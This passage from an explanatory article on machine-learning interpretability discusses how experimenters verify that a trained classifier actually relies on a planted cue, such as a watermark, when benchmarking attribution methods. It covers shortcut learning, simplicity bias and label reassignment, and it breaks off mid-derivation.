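# Verifying that a trained model relies on a planted signal

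## What it means for a model to rely on a planted signal

A planted signal, or cue, is a feature that predicts the correct answer and that an experimenter deliberately adds to a machine-learning model's inputs. Researchers plant cues mainly to test attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. If a model relies on the cue, a sound attribution method should give the cue a high score, and the experimenter can check this because they know where the cue is. But a model trained on data that contain a cue may not use it. Researchers need further experiments to show that it does, and they ran most of the foundational ones between 2018 and 2024.

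Most of the models in these tests are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cancer" or "healthy", usually with a probability for each. Developers collect examples with known labels and adjust the internal numbers (the weights) of a neural network until its outputs match those labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples they kept out of training. The network's rule for assigning labels is contained in its weights rather than written down by a person, so no one can simply read it.

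A model may learn a bad rule from its training data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical set of X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, where the centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Since the centre sees far more cancer, the timestamp predicts cancer, and a network may learn to use it. Real datasets have similar faults. *ExSum* (2022) describes a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive chest X-rays come from a single pneumonia hospital and carry a watermark of its name. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) points out that pneumonia patients are also more likely to have a catheter, so a network trained to detect pneumonia may detect catheters instead.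 Measuring accuracy does little to reveal such shortcuts, because they also work on test images that come from the same source as the training images. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) starts from this problem.

Attribution methods are supposed to warn people when a model relies on a shortcut such as a timestamp. For an image they produce a heat map, and a bright patch over the timestamp would alert a radiologist. But the heat map itself is hard to check, because on natural data nobody knows which features the network uses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that when a map looks odd, a single inspection cannot settle whether the method has failed or has correctly exposed a fault in the model. People also can't list every possible shortcut beforehand. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning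 models work?*, Serena Booth, one of the researchers behind the timestamp example, mentions image resolution as a possible shortcut, which few people would notice by eye.

Experimenters therefore plant a signal themselves. Suppose an experimenter takes unmarked chest scans, half of them from patients with cancer, and stamps a small watermark in the corner of every cancerous scan but no healthy one. The watermark is the cue, and the competing features are everything else in the scans that predicts the label, especially the tumour.

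### Four claims about the watermark

Someone who says that a network trained on these scans "uses the watermark" could mean any of the following:

1. The watermark predicts the label.
2. The network's outputs change when the watermark changes.
3. The network needs the watermark to reach its accuracy.
4. The network uses nothing else.

The claim that the watermark predicts the label is about the scans, and it is true before any model is trained. The other three claims are about the trained network. For testing attribution methods, reliance means that the network's outputs depend on the cue, as shown by how those outputs change when only the cue changes.

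A toy version shows how much the claims can differ. Each scan has only two yes-or-no features, a visible tumour and a watermark. In the experimenter's data, the cancerous scans have both and the healthy scans have neither, so four simple rules for answering "cancer" fit the data perfectly.

| Answer "cancer" if the scan has | Accuracy on the data | Answer for a healthy scan with a watermark added | Answer for a cancerous scan with its watermark removed | Accuracy once every watermark is gone |
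|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tumour | 100% | healthy | cancer | 100% |
| a watermark | 100% | cancer | healthy | 50% |
| a tumour or a watermark | 100% | cancer | cancer | 100% |
| a tumour and a watermark | 100% | healthy | healthy | 50% |

The watermark always predicts the label, but that is the only one of the four claims that holds for the classifier that answers "cancer" whenever it detects a tumour. The other three fail because changing the watermark never changes the classifier's answers, removing every watermark doesn't reduce its accuracy, and it uses something else, the tumour. All four claims hold for the classifier that responds to the watermark alone.

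The two mixed rules show that the claims about the model differ in strength. Under "a tumour or a watermark", adding the watermark to a healthy scan changes the answer, so the classifier relies on the cue, but it does not need the cue because a tumour alone produces the same answer. Under "a tumour and a watermark", the classifier needs the cue but also uses the tumour. If a classifier uses only the cue and does better than a constant answer, it needs the cue, and if it needs the cue, its outputs must change with the cue. The converses do not hold, and none of these claims follows from the fact that the cue predicts the label.

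Training may not produce the rule the experimenter intended, because several rules can fit the data equally well. Suppose every cancerous scan in a collection has a watermark and no healthy scan does. A model could classify every scan correctly by checking for the watermark, for signs of cancer, for either, or for both. These four rules give different answers only for healthy scans with a watermark and cancerous scans without one, and the collection contains neither. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of equally good models the Rashomon effect. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it to argue that a perfect score on designed data is no evidence that a network has learned the designed rule. One network trained for the paper reached 100% accuracy while ignoring one of the two planted objects.

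A trained network can rely mostly on the image even when a planted caption is always correct. For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab picture carried the word "cab"; at 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy indicated that the networks had used the image more than the caption at every noise level, including zero. For cucumbers, the balance shifted with the noise. The same network can therefore treat a planted cue differently from one class to the next, and a single figure for the whole model would hide this. Kim and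 colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited by calling their ground truth approximate. Good accuracy without captions shows that a network doesn't need them, but it may still use them when they are present. A network that labels a picture "cab" whenever it contains either a cab or the word "cab" would perform equally well.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Two terms from logic help describe the mixed rules. A cue is *sufficient* for a prediction if adding it to an input makes the network give that prediction, and *necessary* if removing it makes the network stop giving that prediction. To test for either, the experimenter compares the network's outputs on a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for the cue. Here, the pair is a scan with the watermark and the same scan without it.

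A single pair of scans, one with the watermark and one without, cannot distinguish sufficiency from necessity. If adding the watermark changes the answer from "healthy" to "cancer", removing it changes the answer back. The two tests differ in what else the scan contains. To test sufficiency, the experimenter adds the watermark to healthy scans, where nothing else supports the answer "cancer". To test necessity, she removes it from cancerous scans, where a tumour still supports that answer. If the model answers "cancer" whenever a scan contains a tumour or a watermark, the watermark is sufficient but not necessary. If the model requires both, the watermark is necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests will therefore miss one kind of reliance.

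Real networks are less tidy, and both properties come in degrees. They vary across inputs: if the watermark turns 930 of 1,000 healthy scans into "cancer", it is sufficient for 93% of them. This fits what people usually mean by the word. According to *ExSum*, someone who says that a model relies on a spurious correlation is making a general claim, roughly that the model will respond to the watermark in any image that has one. The output can also move without the label changing. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of a component S of an input x as

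g = f(x) − f(x \ S),

where f(x) is the model's output for the whole input and f(x \ S) its output once the experimenter has removed S. Say a network gives a cancerous scan a 0.94 probability of cancer with the watermark and 0.61 without. The importance of the watermark is then 0.33. The network relies on it, although the answer is "cancer" both times.

This formula measures necessity, so it also misses features that can substitute for each other. If a model follows the rule "a tumour or a watermark" and a scan has both, removing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged. The formula therefore gives each an importance of zero, although together they account for the whole prediction. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that score an attribution method by deleting the features it ranks highest. When either of two features is enough for the prediction, the one deleted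 first looks useless.

In a stronger sense of need, the task itself can require the signal. In the toy data, the tumour alone is enough for a perfect score, so no classifier has to use the watermark, even if a particular one does. Experimenters can change that by label reassignment, which replaces labels at random so that the original features predict them less well or not at all.

### Two senses of ground truth

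An attribution test compares scores with a ground truth, a term for which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings. Ground truth about the data is which features are responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. Ground truth about the model is which features influence its predictions, whether or not it has learned the right relationship. For the watermarked scans, the ground truth about the data is the same for every classifier in the table, but the ground truth about the model differs in every row.

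An attribution method describes a model, so a test of it requires the second sense. Under this sense, even a mediocre classifier can be used in the test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, use a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.63. They obtain the ground truth by removing components and recording how the outputs change, which can be done as well with a poor classifier as with a good one. If they had taken the ground truth from the data, a classifier this weak would have made it worthless.

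Much recent work still takes the correct attributions from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on artificial tables with 20 features and derives the correct attributions from the formula that produced the labels. It then scores attribution methods only on samples that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 921 of every 1,000 depending on the dataset. This precaution is sensible but partial, since all four classifiers in the toy example are correct on every scan and the filter couldn't tell them apart. The design does narrow the possibilities. In the simplest dataset, 15 of the 20 features are pure noise, so an accurate network has to use the other five, though it can still weight them differently from the formula.

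*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same distribution of backgrounds for every class, and therefore assumes that the regions the model uses match the shapes. Equalising the backgrounds prevents the model from using them to tell the classes apart, but it doesn't establish which part of a shape the model uses. Zhang and colleagues had already asked how anyone would know whether a network identifies a square by its whole area, its straight lines or just its corners. If it uses just the corners, a ground truth that covers the whole square is too large, and an attribution method that correctly marks only the corners will lose points.

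*XAI-Units* (2025) draws the strictest conclusion, that testers should trust ground truth from synthetic data only when they pair the data with a handcrafted model. That seems stricter than necessary if the tester measures what a trained model does.

### The cost of assuming reliance

Suppose the experimenter skips that measurement. She trains a network on the watermarked scans, sees 100% accuracy, and takes the watermark as the ground truth. She then grades an attribution method using Zhou and colleagues' share of attribution, which here is the sum of the absolute scores of the watermark's pixels divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all pixels. She expects a share near 100%.

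Now suppose the network has learned to detect tumours and ignores the watermark. An attribution method that describes it faithfully assigns the watermark no importance and scores zero. A method that responds to sharp edges, whatever the network does, will highlight the printed letters and score higher. The experimenter would then rank the two methods in the wrong order and could not tell from her results that she had. Mucsányi and colleagues describe Guided Backpropagation, a once popular method, as close to an edge detector, because its maps keep the outline of the object even after testers replace the network's weights with random ones.

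The caption experiment led to a published example of this. Kim and colleagues showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption each were to the network. Overall, people correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs with captions that were always correct, people judged the caption more important. Kim and colleagues counted this as a failure of the maps, because their caption-free test had pointed to the picture. If they had assumed that a network would rely on a caption that was always correct, they would have counted it as a success. Mucsányi and colleagues make that assumption when discussing the same maps. They expect the attribution to fall wholly on the caption, and because the maps from one method, SmoothGrad, seem to come closest, they conclude that it "seems to be a great explainability method".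 The mistake seems easy to make, since the same chapter warns readers against judging explanations by what people expect a model to use.

A model may rely on a planted signal and on other features too. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who had paired images of dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly matched the class. Adebayo and colleagues found that their network was accurate on the background alone and concluded that a correct attribution should fall solely on the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. Their network used both, so the 2020 test would have penalized a method for correctly highlighting the animal.

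## Planting a cue that the network will learn

An experimenter who plants a cue has to decide how visible it should be, whether it always appears in the same place, whether one class carries it or each class has its own, how many examples contain it, and how often it agrees with the label. These decisions affect whether the network learns the cue and, if it does, how precisely the experimenter can say where a correct attribution should fall. Making the cue agree with the label every time does not guarantee that the network will learn it.

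### Why perfect agreement is not enough

The tumour and the watermark both predict the label perfectly in the watermarked scans, so which one a network uses depends largely on which is easier to extract.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of single objects, each in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets they tied two of these properties together, so that every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, for instance, and either property was enough to give the label. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read each property from the network's internal activations. When shape and colour were tied, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were tied, it recovered shape better than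 texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less recoverable property was harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The decoder had already shown the same order (colour, then shape, then texture) on untrained networks with random weights. An experimenter can therefore forecast with little compute whether a network will rely on her cue, by checking before training how well a decoder recovers the cue and its competitors. This is only a forecast, because the network's outputs may not depend on everything a decoder can recover.

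A smaller experiment in the same paper did measure which feature the network used. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one that requires an exclusive-or, a comparison of digits that no linear layer can make. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. They then tested the network on data where only one of the two features was still informative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

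Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. If a feature is a single number, with positive examples above zero and negative ones below, one cut separates the classes. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature is more complex even though it predicts the label equally well.

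Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each input had one simple (one-cut) feature and 49 complex (five-band) features, each perfectly predictive on its own. They then shuffled the values of chosen features among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. The result held with 249 complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so they were able to learn them. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, showing that after training, the weights on the simple feature exceed those on a three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input features.

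Their image dataset comes closer to a planted cue. They stacked a handwritten digit above each photograph, a zero for cars and a one for trucks. Four architectures learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

A network can rely on a simple cue that is wrong one time in twenty even when a more complex cue is always right. Shah and colleagues made a simple feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and paired it with seven-band features that were always right. Their networks still scored only about 95% on test data and fell to chance when the noisy feature was shuffled. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. A network may therefore learn a planted watermark easily, but it may ignore a more complex cue, such as a particular arrangement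 of several shapes, in favor of a simpler one, however closely the complex cue matches the label.

It is less clear how far this carries over to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are still far from the networks in most attribution tests. Complexity is also not the only influence. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which returned to the design with colours, textures and shapes, names learning order and position in its title. In the caption experiment, the networks relied more on the picture of the cab than on a caption that was always right, and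 printed words may not be a simple feature for a network that has to learn to recognise them.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to learn because its rule is simple, or because it is large or strong. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups these advantages under *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. It distinguishes availability from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Of two features, it calls the more predictive but less available one the core feature and the other the shortcut.

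To vary the two properties separately, they generate artificial data. For each example they pick a label y, either +1 or −1, and then draw two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ, where μ differs between the features. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so the predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign matches the label. It depends only on μ:

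μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

They then turn the two numbers into an input x with 100 entries:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and the *amplification* α sets how strongly each feature appears. Amplification does not change predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive constant preserves its sign. It would therefore not affect an ideal classifier, so if it affects a trained network, the cause lies in the network and its training. Hermann and colleagues can also lower a feature's availability by passing it through layers of a random network, a method they call nesting.

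After training they test the network on 900 probes, a 30-by-30 grid of values of z_s and z_c. On the grid the two features point to different labels as often as to the same one. The score for reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's decision, coded here as 0 or 1 so that the score runs from −1 to +1. A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The score is comparative: a network that uses both features equally gets zero, and so does one that uses neither.

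A good classifier should normally use the shortcut to some extent, since it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the trained model's, and call the difference the *shortcut bias*. In their main setting, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and their predictivities are 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut. The optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

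When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the trained networks favoured the more amplified one. When the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53. This bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

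In images, a factor much smaller than 64 was enough to bias a network towards one cue. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on a blank image and used the colour of each shape to encode one of the two hidden numbers. The base size was 400 pixels, under 1% of the image, and they made the circle up to five times as large. At four times the base size, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was the less predictive shape. Enlarging a planted cue is therefore a simple way to make it more available.

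How much a network relies on a cue also depends on how predictive and available the competing features are. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background, turning it grey, filtering out its fine detail or adding noise. These changes made the networks rely more on the bird. Pretraining on other images also changed how available the features were, so a cue that works on one network needs to be checked again on another.

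Their mathematical account covers wide two-layer networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a linear network, amplification creates no bias. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. By that rule, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a competing feature at 0.9 once the cue's amplification is about 1.24 times as great. I would take that figure as showing the direction of the effect, not the exact amplification needed, because the derivation assumes small variances and replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference between the features only appears in the ninth derivative.

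### How many examples carry the cue

Every input in that artificial data contains both features, at varying strengths. A watermark is present in only some inputs, so the experimenter also has to choose how many examples will carry it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse the case where a shortcut dominates because most training examples have it.

Lim and colleagues also use the neural tangent kernel, and split the network's output into the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs across the data that training fits at its own speed. The error in each pattern shrinks with training time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues treat the data as clusters, each with a share π of the examples, a mean μ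 and a variance σ². They prove that, in linear networks, patterns aligned with the larger clusters have the larger eigenvalues. If most examples belong to clusters that share the cue, the network learns the cue early.

A feature that the network learns early could still lose its lead by the end of training. Lim and colleagues show that it need not. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, cluster k contributes to the trained network's output with a weight of size

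|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (Σ π_i σ_i² + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where ‖μ_k‖ is the length of the mean and the sum runs over all clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the examples each and two with 5% each, and set all lengths and variances to 1. A large cluster then has a weight of 0.45/1.45, or 0.31, and a small one 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. Now reduce the variances to 0.001. The weights become 0.998 and 0.980, and the difference in size hardly matters. Giving the cue to more examples therefore strengthens its influence only if the examples within a cluster vary, as natural images do.

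Lim and colleagues also turn availability into a number that an experimenter can compute for real data. Let g be the list of labels that the cue alone would assign to the training examples, and K the matrix of kernel values between them. Availability is then

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

which is high when the cue's labels line up with the patterns that the network learns fastest. They tried it on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. The patch appeared on 95% of the digits in one class and 5% of those in the other, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from a single pixel to 7 by 7. On two natural image datasets, a ResNet-18's predictions were closer to a shortcut label than to the true one, and the shortcut label had the higher availability.

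These results have limits, several of which Lim and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs concern linear networks, and the result about learning speed also assumes infinite width. The length of a cluster's mean raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so a cluster that is learned faster may have less influence on the trained network. The availability score can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true label. Their evidence that the leading patterns follow the patch or the background is of little use here, because it relies on gradient saliency maps, which are a kind of attribution map, and planted cues are supposed to test attribution maps.

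### Choosing the cue

A large, bold cue is easier for the network to learn, but people most need attribution methods to find faint artefacts that they would not notice themselves. Zhou and colleagues therefore planted artefacts in photographs of birds at five levels of visibility. The artefacts were a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. The watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. The affected region stayed the same at every level, so a change in the target's size could not explain a change in an attribution score.

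Zhou and colleagues' main experiment shows that a network can fail to learn a cue well enough for a test even when nothing else in the image predicts the label. They trained 100 networks from random weights, using 1,000 training photographs per class. They assigned the labels at random, so only the artefact predicted the label, and it did so perfectly. Only 70% of the networks passed 95% test accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues computed attribution scores only for those. The rest may have learned the artefact in part.

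If the cue always appears in the same place, the experimenter knows exactly which pixels matter, but the network may learn something simpler than the full cue, such as the brightness of one corner pixel. Varying the position makes that harder but widens the area in which a correct attribution might fall. Zhou and colleagues compromise by placing the watermark at random inside a fixed rectangle and counting the whole rectangle as the target. *CENDRe* (2026) uses artificial time series and sets no such boundary. It inserts a square, triangular or rounded bump, 40 steps long, at a random point in a noisy signal of 400 steps. A target that covers every possible position therefore covers the entire signal, and any attribution method would place 100% of its scores inside it. A tester can instead use the bump's actual position in each example, but examples without a bump then have no target.

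That difficulty arises whenever only one class carries the cue. A network trained on the watermarked scans can classify a scan as healthy because its corner is empty, in which case highlighting the empty corner is correct. Zhou and colleagues found that saliency maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a test that scores only marked images will overstate how well the methods work.

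Giving each class its own cue does not remove the problem. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can ignore the bottom edge and predict "negative" whenever the top has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the *joint effective region*, which is every input position that any version of the cue could alter, whichever version a particular image has. In their text experiment, they changed every article in positive beer reviews to "the" and every article in negative ones to "a", so both versions of the cue occupy the same positions, about 8% of the text. The classifiers reached over 97% accuracy.

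When the planted shape varies within a class, a network can learn different rules for identifying that class. In one *CENDRe* dataset, each example in one class contains one of two shapes, chosen at random, and the other class contains only the noisy signal. A network could learn to recognise both shapes, or just detect that something has disturbed the signal. Both rules give the right label, but they use different parts of the shape.

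The last factor is how often the cue agrees with the label. If the cue is sometimes wrong, it no longer yields full accuracy alone, and the network can improve its accuracy by using other features. In the caption experiment, this noise shifted the balance for cucumbers. Noise also creates training examples in which the cue and its competitors point to different labels, and only such examples separate the four rules for the watermarked scans. But they do so by penalising the rule that follows the cue, which is the rule the experimenter wants the network to learn. Perfect agreement is therefore the better default, as long as the cue is also highly available or its competitors are weak. Two well-known datasets show what can happen when that second condition is in doubt.

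### Dogs, birds and their backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. They trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs, then tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. The network chose the animal paired with the background 97% of the time. This is good evidence that it had learned the association and that a background alone was enough to produce the answer.

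Their test of attribution methods needed the stronger claim that the network ignores the animal, because it compared each method's heat maps with an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background. In the re-test by Zhou and colleagues, a network also did well on the animals alone, which showed that a network trained on these data can use both the animal and the background. That network was trained separately, so the result does not prove that the original network used the animals.

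The original paper calls for similar caution because its planted backgrounds competed with another strong signal. The backgrounds predicted the label perfectly and filled most of the image, but Adebayo and colleagues had trained the same architecture to tell dogs from birds with 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures without them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues also used a relaxed version, weighting the ideal map by the method's attribution for the same background without the animal. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. VarGrad, a method based on how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 against the ideal map, ranking second to last of 15 methods, but 0.98 against the relaxed map, ranking first. Because the relaxed map is partly the method's own output, a high score may reflect consistency more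 than correctness.

Zhou and colleagues raise another objection. A heat map that highlights the whole background and leaves out the dog does not prove that the dog didn't matter. The highlighted area has a dog-shaped hole, and the edge of that hole is enough to identify a dog, so a network that recognises dogs by their contours could still be using the foreground. This problem arises because the cue is the background, and the dog determines where its border falls. A watermark confined to a fixed rectangle avoids the problem because its border is the same in every image.

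### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the BAM dataset by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene image and appeared at a random location. The dataset had 1,000 images for every combination, 100,000 in all, and each image had both an object label and a scene label.

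In Yang and Kim's images, every object appears equally often in every scene, so a network can't use one to predict the other. They trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels. The object network was 91.1% accurate on the full images and 9.7% accurate once they removed the objects, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The scene network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 9.8% when they replaced the scenes with grey. An attribution method should therefore give the pasted object more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

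The dispute is about a second set of scene classifiers, for which Yang and Kim used pasted dogs as a cue. They define a feature's *commonality*, k, as the share of classes in which it appears. At k = 0.1, dogs appear in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, so a dog identifies the class. At k = 0.3, a dog narrows the choice to three classes, and at k = 1.0, it is in every image and does not help predict the label. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as k increased. They tested this by measuring accuracy on bamboo forests with the dog present and with it removed.

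| Commonality k | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy without the dog | 78% | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Zhou and colleagues object that a network never needs the dog, because the scene alone predicts the label perfectly. The table partly supports them. Even when a dog always meant a bamboo forest, the network still recognised 78% of the forests without a dog. But that rate had fallen by 19 percentage points, so the network was not relying on the scene alone.

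Zhou and colleagues also doubt the measurement. At k = 0.1 the training set has no bamboo forests without a dog, so the network may fail on such an image because it is unfamiliar. That explanation seems incomplete, because the training set at k = 1.0 has none either and that network loses only two points. A likelier reason is that at k = 0.1 none of the other scenes has a dog, so the network still relies on the cue by treating a missing dog as evidence against a bamboo forest.

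Yang and Kim claim only relative importance, which requires less evidence than the ideal map for dogs and birds. Their numbers support a coarse version of the claim. The loss is between 14 and 21 points for every k up to 0.6 and close to zero from 0.7 upwards, with no steady decline as k rises. The measurements therefore support giving the dog more importance at k = 0.2 than at k = 0.9, but not ranking k = 0.2 above k = 0.5. Yang and Kim made this check on only one scene class. To rule out the scene as an alternative, an experimenter would have to make it less predictive of the label, which is the purpose of label reassignment.

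## Weakening the competing features

Zhou and colleagues weaken the competing features by changing the labels, leaving the features themselves in the images. If a coin toss decides whether a scan is labelled "cancer", no feature of the original scan predicts the label, including features that an experimenter doesn't know about and so couldn't remove.

### Reassigning the labels

For two classes, the procedure has three steps:

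1. Keep each example's label with probability r, and flip it otherwise.
2. Add the cue according to the new label, for instance by stamping a watermark on every scan whose new label is "cancer".
3. Train the network on these scans and their new labels, then test it on held-out scans that have gone through the same two steps.

In a set of 1,000 scans, half of them with a tumour, and with r = 0.8, about 400 of the tumour scans keep the label "cancer" and about 100 are flipped to "healthy". Among the scans without a tumour, about 400 stay "healthy" and about 100 are flipped to "cancer". The experimenter then adds a watermark to every scan labelled "cancer" and no others, so the watermark always matches the label, while the presence or absence of a tumour matches it only about 80% of the time.

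The test labels need to be flipped in the same way as the training labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks, given enough data, can learn the original classes as well as the best possible classifier even when many training labels are wrong. With two classes, this holds as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. A network trained at r = 0.8 could therefore ignore the watermark, learn to detect tumours, and score close to 100% on test scans with their original labels, but it would score about 80% on the reassigned labels.

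*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) had already made the same two changes to the data for a different purpose. Its Colored MNIST task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and each digit then gets a colour that matches the new label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. The aim was to find training methods that ignore the colour. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) points out that flipping 25% of the labels in both training and testing limits a network that uses only the digit to 75% accuracy. A network given the digits only in grey reached 73.0%.

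### The cue-blind ceiling

That 75% is an example of a *cue-blind ceiling*, written p*, the highest expected accuracy that a classifier can reach without using the cue. To derive it, suppose a classifier ignores the cue and identifies the original label correctly for a share q of the examples. It matches the new label if it was right about the original and the label stayed, or if it was wrong and the label flipped. Its expected accuracy is therefore

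qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two:

p* = max(r, 1 − r).

A classifier that predicts 90% of the original labels correctly scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% at r = 0.8. At r = 0.5 it scores 50%, however accurately it predicts the original labels. Lowering r further doesn't help, because at r = 0.2 a classifier that has learned the original classes perfectly can answer the opposite and score 80%. This holds for any network, provided the flips are random and independent of everything in the image.

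With more than two classes, the experimenter chooses a table of probabilities, where R_ij is the chance that an example of class i receives the new label j. A cue-blind classifier that answers j for an example of class i is right with probability R_ij. Zhou and colleagues therefore bound its accuracy by the largest entry in the table:

p* = max R_ij, over all i and j.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose there are three equally common classes. Examples of the first always keep their label, while examples of the other two receive any of the three labels with equal probability. The largest entry is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Averaging the best achievable accuracy over the classes gives a tighter ceiling of (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or about 56%.

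With more classes, the experimenter also has to change more labels. If she keeps each label with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the other K − 1 classes, the original features become useless only at r = 1/K. With ten classes, that means changing 90% of the labels. The proof by Priebe and colleagues has the same threshold, so a network with enough data can still learn the original classes at any r above 1/K.

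### What a high score proves

The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, and on a finite test set a cue-blind classifier can beat it by luck. Suppose the test set has 200 images and p* is 0.8. The best cue-blind classifier gets 160 right on average, and its chance of getting at least k right is

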